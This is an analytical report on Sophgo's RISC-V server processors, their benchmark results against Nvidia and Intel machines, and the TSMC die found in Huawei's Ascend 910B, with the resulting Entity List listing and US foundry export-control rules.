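Brown and Jamieson (2024), in *Performance characterisation of the 64-core SG2042 RISC-V CPU for HPC*, looked for the cause with the NAS Parallel Benchmarks, a NASA suite whose programs stress different parts of a machine. On the program that depends almost entirely on arithmetic, the SG2042 was second only to the EPYC and beat a 26-core Intel chip. On the program that sorts integers, which accesses memory unpredictably, the SG2042's performance stopped improving at 16 cores and was far behind the rest. Brown and Jamieson concluded that the memory system was the chip's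 greatest bottleneck. They suspected that its memory controllers were less advanced than its rivals', but found little documentation to confirm this.

Brown and Day (2025), in *Investigations of multi-socket high core count RISC-V for HPC workloads*, repeated the five core NAS programs on an experimental system with two SG2042s to check whether the limits came from the Pioneer workstation rather than the chip. They found the same limits, so the chip is the cause.

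Sophgo's next server chip, the SG2044, fixed much of this. It has 32 memory channels instead of four, twice the cache per cluster, and version 1.0 of the vector extension, which standard compilers support. Its cores are an updated C920 and ran at 2.6 GHz in the machine that Sophgo made available to Brown (*Is RISC-V ready for High Performance Computing?*, 2025).

The SG2044 was 1.08 to 1.30 times as fast as the SG2042 when each used one core, and 1.52 to 4.91 times as fast when each used all 64. With 64 cores, the largest gain was on integer sorting, where the SG2042 had stalled, and the smallest was on the arithmetic program, where memory had not limited the SG2042. These results are consistent with Sophgo having mainly improved access to memory. The AMD EPYC 7742, a 2019 design, was still about twice as fast as the SG2044 on three larger simulation programs when both used 64 cores.

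Vector instructions did not always help. On one NAS program, turning them on made a single SG2044 core run at well under half its normal speed. Brown found that the core mispredicted which instructions would come next about twice as many times when running the vector version, but left a full explanation to later work.

### The SG2044 in 2026

A group led from the University of Bologna has since built the SG2044 into Monte Cimone, a research cluster of RISC-V machines. In *Toward Open ISA Supercomputing*, Venieri, Madella and colleagues (2026) compared the SG2044 in October with Nvidia's Grace and Intel's Xeon Platinum 8480+, using the same compiler and mathematical library on all three. The Nvidia and Intel machines each had two processors, so the comparison is between whole computers.

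| | Sophgo SG2044 | Nvidia Grace | Intel Xeon 8480+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cores | 64 | 144 | 112 |
| Linpack, billions of 64-bit operations a second | 294 | 2,818 | 5,210 |
| Memory bandwidth, GB a second | 107 | 662 | 409 |
| Peak average power, watts (approximate) | 95 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Reading a prompt on 64 cores, tokens a second | 64.6 | 340 | 427 |
| Generating text on 64 cores, tokens a second | 17.4 | 50.9 | 14.0 |

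Linpack, which solves a large set of equations, is the standard test for ranking supercomputers. The SG2044 was nearly 10 times slower on it than the Nvidia machine and 18 times slower than the Intel one. Much of the gap comes from vector processing, because each Intel core has two 512-bit vector units, while each Sophgo core has only 128-bit vectors. The SG2044 uses far less power, though, and reached about three-quarters of the Intel machine's efficiency on this test.

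On the same test, a machine with two of Sophgo's older SG2042 chips performed 236 billion operations a second, about 12% of the 2 trillion that the company's draft specification implies.

*Monte Cimone v3* (Venieri, Manoni and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the group, reported 258 billion for the SG2044 in May. The October tests used a newer version of the mathematical library, which may explain some of the improvement.

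The last row of the table is the most surprising. Running gpt-oss-20b, an open language model from OpenAI, the SG2044 generated text faster than the Intel machine and produced more text per unit of energy than either rival. The energy advantage over Grace, about 30%, is a real strength, but the win over Intel is less convincing. Generating text depends mostly on memory bandwidth, and the Intel machine has almost four times as much, so it should have been well ahead. The Intel machine was only about six times as fast with 64 cores as with one. The software was probably making poor use of a machine whose memory is divided between two processors.

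Whether the SG2044 counts as a server-class chip depends on the standard. Venieri and colleagues call it the most advanced RISC-V server processor on sale. Two months earlier, *Porting and Benchmarking Chapel on Emerging RISC-V Hardware* (2026) stated that no RISC-V machine comparable to x86 servers was publicly available, and tested the older SG2042 as one of the best substitutes. The two papers may not disagree, since a chip can be the best RISC-V server chip on sale and still be about 10 times slower than its competitors.

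The October study's hardware table also lists the SG2044 as a product of TSMC's 12-nanometre process, but no statement from either company supports the entry. Sophgo gives 2025 as the chip's release year. TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo by then, but production could have begun well before the release.

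## Sophgo's orders at TSMC, before and after the 2024 cut-off

Before October 2024, Sophgo was one of TSMC's many Chinese customers. It was not yet on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of parties to which nobody may send goods covered by US export rules without a licence. Zhan's other company, Bitmain, had been buying chips from TSMC for years. According to Sun, TSMC made Sophgo's main products from 2021 onwards, including the BM1684X, the SG2042 and the BM1690.

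### Getting chips made at TSMC

Industry insiders cited by Li say TSMC checks new Chinese customers closely, especially if they want computing or radio-frequency chips. Applicants have to document what their product is for and who else is in their supply chain, and TSMC turns many away. Some of these firms reach its factories through design-service companies such as Alchip and Global Unichip. Li doesn't cover how often TSMC rechecks existing customers. The Bitmain connection may have helped Sophgo, but how TSMC assessed it is unknown.

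The Bitmain units IC Link and WiseCore Technology may have offered a similar route, as the Macau dean Richard Hu claimed. Taiwan fined the units in 2021 for recruiting engineers, so the fines do not support his claim. Asia Times does not name any firm that used the route or any chip made that way, so the claim remains unproven. TSMC was shipping to Sophgo directly, so the claim is not needed to explain Sophgo's access.

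US export rules apply to TSMC's factories in Taiwan because their equipment includes US technology (Reuters, *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe*). The rules have barred Huawei from obtaining chips made with US equipment since 2020 (Taipei Times, 2024). TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020.

The US also restricts chips by computing power, regardless of which Chinese company is buying them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced these controls in October 2022 and revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). At the same time, it added two other Chinese designers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries to the Entity List and required foundries to get licences before supplying them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions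 on Advanced Chips*. Sophgo was not added in that round, but the controls still restricted any chip as powerful as the Ascend 910B, which is above the main licensing threshold, even if Sophgo intended to keep all the chips for itself.

### The die in the Ascend 910B

On 9 October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights reported finding an Ascend 910B on a Huawei Atlas 300T A2, a card for training neural networks. The firm took the processor apart and identified one of its dies as TSMC's. On 18 October The Information reported that the Commerce Department was investigating whether TSMC had supplied Huawei. TSMC said it would act promptly on any potential problem and inform the authorities where necessary.

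In its annual report for 2024, TSMC wrote that it had told US and Taiwanese authorities in October that one type of chip it made for a customer "might have been diverted" to a restricted party or built into that party's product. It did not name the customer. Reuters reported on 27 October that TSMC had suspended shipments to Sophgo, citing two unnamed people. Sources also told Reuters that the die in the Huawei processor matched one Sophgo had ordered.

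Sophgo said the same day that it had never had any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei and had always complied with US export law. It also said it had sent TSMC a detailed investigation report proving that it had nothing to do with the case. Neither Asia Times nor Sun describes the report's contents. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping to China any chips made at 7 nanometres or below that could be used for AI.

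The evidence that TSMC made the die is stronger than the evidence that Sophgo ordered it. TechInsights examined the processor, and TSMC's annual report is consistent with its finding. The link to Sophgo depends on anonymous sources, though TSMC's decision to cut Sophgo off makes them more believable.

If the sources are right, coincidence is implausible, because two companies would not independently arrive at the same layout for a large processor. HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design arm, developed the 910B, so Sophgo was probably ordering a Huawei design. It might not have known whose design it was, for instance if another company had brought it the work, but Sophgo has not offered this explanation.

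In a letter of August 2026, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), went further and called Sophgo a Huawei "front company", which would mean that it was acting for Huawei under its own name. The letter cites only the research firm SemiAnalysis, and Huawei is not among Sophgo's known shareholders. Sophgo could be a front without Huawei owning any of it, but proving that would require evidence of contracts or payments, and none is public.

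### The Entity List entry

The US government announced Sophgo's listing on 15 January 2025, and it took effect the next day. Some accounts misdate it to December 2024, possibly because Reuters reported that month that the listing was planned.

The official notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), names 16 companies. Three are at the centre of the business: Sophgo Technologies Ltd. in Beijing, Xiamen Sophgo Technologies and Sophon Technology (Beijing). The other Chinese companies are:

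- the Sophgo companies in Qingdao, Wuhan and Wuxi
- Fujian Sophon, Fujian Suanxin and Suanli (Fujian)
- Jiangsu Suanxin, Chengdu Suanze, Shanghai Suanhu and Tianjin Shunhua
- Quliang Electronics, in the city of Quanzhou

The last two, Sophgo Technologies Pte. and PowerAir, are in Singapore. The notice does not explain how PowerAir or Quliang is connected with Sophgo. South China Morning Post's *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor* (2025) counts 27 companies because it includes other additions made the same day.

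The bureau gave the same reasons for listing all 16. It said they had supported the development of advanced chips that further China's weapons programmes and high-tech surveillance, supplied Chinese public security users, and "pose a risk of diversion to Huawei". The last reason is weaker than a finding that Sophgo had diverted chips. A committee of officials can list a company by majority vote if there is "reasonable cause to believe" that the company is involved in harmful activity or might become involved. The notice contains no evidence about particular orders.

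The Bureau of Industry and Security added in its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025), that Sophgo and others were acting "at the behest of Beijing". It gave no evidence for this either.

The listing also covers chips made outside the United States with US technology. TSMC therefore needs a licence to supply Sophgo, which the bureau's policy is to refuse by default. Taiwan's economics ministry has put the Xiamen and Wuhan companies on its own export-control list, according to the sanctions database OpenSanctions.

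In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned in its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) that Huawei's 910B processor had probably been developed or produced in violation of US rules, and that companies using it risked prosecution. The bureau argued more generally that any Chinese AI chip above the threshold would probably have needed a licence at some stage. The guidance does not mention Sophgo or TSMC.

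### How many dies TSMC made

Estimates of the quantity range from hundreds of thousands to about three million, but they do not all count the same thing. The highest come from Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, and from SemiAnalysis's estimate of Huawei's supplies in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025).

| Estimate | What it counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
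| Hundreds of thousands | Chips TSMC made for Sophgo "in recent years", type not given | Unnamed public records, cited by Sun |
| Nearly 3 million | Chips that matched Sophgo's design and probably reached Huawei | Heim, quoted by Reuters; method not explained |
| More than 2.9 million | Ascend dies that Huawei received from TSMC | Patel and colleagues; calculation in an earlier SemiAnalysis article |

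Sun's figure is the least useful for the Huawei case because it could include camera chips and other Sophgo products. It is also unclear what public record would show the size of a customer's orders at TSMC. If Sun meant it as a total for Sophgo, it conflicts with the other two figures.

The two higher figures are close, but Heim and SemiAnalysis could have used the same information, so they may not confirm each other independently. Moolenaar's letter, citing SemiAnalysis, values the wafers TSMC made for Sophgo at about $500 million, or about $170 for each of 2.9 million dies. If SemiAnalysis worked from the value of the wafers, it also had to assume a price per wafer, the number of dies on each wafer and the share of dies that worked. An error in any of these would change the total.

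SemiAnalysis's number is at least consistent with its other estimates. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and forecast 805,000 for 2025, including 653,000 of the newer 910C. Each 910C contains two of the dies, so the processors for both years would need roughly two million. Some of those dies came from the Chinese foundry SMIC, so buying 2.9 million from TSMC would have left Huawei with a large stockpile. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected it to last up to nine more months. That December, a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) reported that TechInsights had found TSMC-made components in the 910C as well, so Huawei could still have been using old stock a year after the cut-off.

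Other details of the order are uncertain. Moolenaar's letter places it in 2023 and 2024, again citing SemiAnalysis. Patel and colleagues describe the Ascend as a 7-nanometre chip, but neither TSMC nor Sophgo has confirmed the process used for the order. It is also unclear which Sophgo company placed it.

### Should TSMC have noticed?

Heim thinks TSMC should have refused the order based on the design alone. He told Reuters that the chip was for AI applications, and that TSMC should not have made it for a company headquartered in China, especially when it might end up with a party like Huawei.

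TSMC also had reasons to be suspicious of the customer. The BM1684X, then Sophgo's fastest video chip, had about a twentieth of the 910B's computing power. If SemiAnalysis is right about the value, $500 million was a lot of money for a company whose last known funding was an A+ round in 2022. But Sophgo was also developing the BM1690 to train large models, and Bitmain had once paid TSMC more than $650 million in advance, so a big order for a big AI chip from one of Zhan's companies may not have looked so strange.

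In its defence, TSMC argued in its annual report that its role "inherently limits its visibility" of who uses its chips after they leave its factories, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025). This is a fair description of the business. For example, TSMC makes phone chips for Qualcomm and MediaTek, which phone makers such as Xiaomi then use (Taipei Times, 2025).

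But that defence applies only to the charge of supplying Huawei. The limits on computing power applied to Sophgo too, so TSMC did not need to know about Huawei to check whether the chip exceeded them.

TSMC may have asked Sophgo about the chip and received a false answer. Before 2025, according to Moolenaar, Chinese companies "could simply lie" to a foundry about a chip's specifications. A foundry has the chip's full layout, but performance also depends on how fast the customer runs the chip. Even so, TSMC could have compared Sophgo's description with the die size and transistor count. Neither what Sophgo told TSMC nor what TSMC checked is public, which makes it hard to determine who was at fault.

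### The investigation of TSMC

In April 2025 two people familiar with the Commerce Department's investigation told Reuters that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle it. The rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, so this figure is consistent with SemiAnalysis's estimate of $500 million in wafers. TSMC said it was cooperating. The department had not yet taken any public action. It normally begins such a case with a "proposed charging letter", which lists the alleged violations and gives the company 30 days to respond.

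The case still appears to be unresolved. The House committee's December 2025 letter praised the department for "holding TSMC accountable", which could suggest that it had already imposed a penalty. But in February 2026 the US equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million in another case, which Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) describes as the second-highest penalty in the bureau's history. Seagate's $300 million fine from 2023 was the highest, so the bureau could not already have fined TSMC $1 billion. Moolenaar still called the TSMC fine "potential" in August 2026, and no settlement has been reported since.

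### The foundry rule and the dispute over it

The bureau responded to the Huawei case with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, announced on the same day as Sophgo's listing. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a foundry must presume that a logic chip made at 14 or 16 nanometres or below is a restricted AI chip. It can overcome the presumption in three ways:

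- The chip's designer is on an approved or authorised list and attests that the chip is below the performance limit.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo such as China, and verifies the number of transistors.
- An approved packaging company verifies the number of transistors.

Transistor count is a crude measure of computing power, but it is much harder for a customer to misstate.

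The rule identified which chips to treat as restricted, but the licence requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, another January 2025 measure, which extended licensing of advanced AI chips to the whole world. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes the two as working "in tandem", with the AI Diffusion Rule targeting smuggling through third countries and the foundry rule targeting back-door access to foundries. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

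In July 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, argued that this had removed the licence requirement that the foundry rule depended on. She wrote that foundries could once again make advanced chips for unvetted intermediaries outside China. The bureau had issued guidance in May and June without mentioning the problem. The Miami Herald reported that senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, had asked the bureau in June to deal with custom chips ordered by subsidiaries of Chinese firms.

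In his August letter, Moolenaar asked the bureau to confirm that the foundry rule was still in force. He believed that TSMC and others were following it, but worried that a foundry might decide it no longer had to. The Commerce Department, Huawei, Sophgo and TSMC did not respond to Reuters reporter Alper's questions about the letter.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) was evidently still treating the rule as valid, since in April 2026 it had extended the deadline for chip designers to apply for approval under it to the end of the year. Warren's claim that the gap had brought back "the very circumstances" of the Huawei case also seems too strong. Sophgo is headquartered in China, and Warren acknowledges in her letter that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, testified that supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would violate US controls. The comparison would be closer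 if one of the Singapore companies had placed Sophgo's order.

On 19 November 2026, a new rule made this dispute largely moot. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the worldwide reach of US controls on advanced chips made abroad. It added licence requirements for five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, with an exclusion for qualifying US-headquartered buyers. It also narrowed the ways a foundry can overcome the presumption for designers without approval.

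TSMC then told its staff to halt affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer had a US licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Until then, TSMC could check some Chinese designs itself and make those that fell below the limits. A source said some Chinese AI-chip designers had still been using TSMC's 7-nanometre process two years after it stopped supplying Sophgo. TSMC now generally limits these customers to 28- and 40-nanometre chips without advanced packaging or high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI processors use. It also has to look more closely at their owners, packaging firms and shipping routes, including when they order through subsidiaries or intermediaries abroad.

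### Sophgo's manufacturing since the cut-off

The new limits probably make little difference to Sophgo, because its Entity List entry also covers older processes. TSMC would need a licence to make even a 28-nanometre chip for the company.

It is unclear who manufactures Sophgo's processors now. The SG2044 was released in 2025, but those chips may have been made before the cut-off. SMIC would be an obvious replacement for TSMC, but Sophgo would have to adapt each design to SMIC's process and have it tested again, and it is not known whether it has done so.
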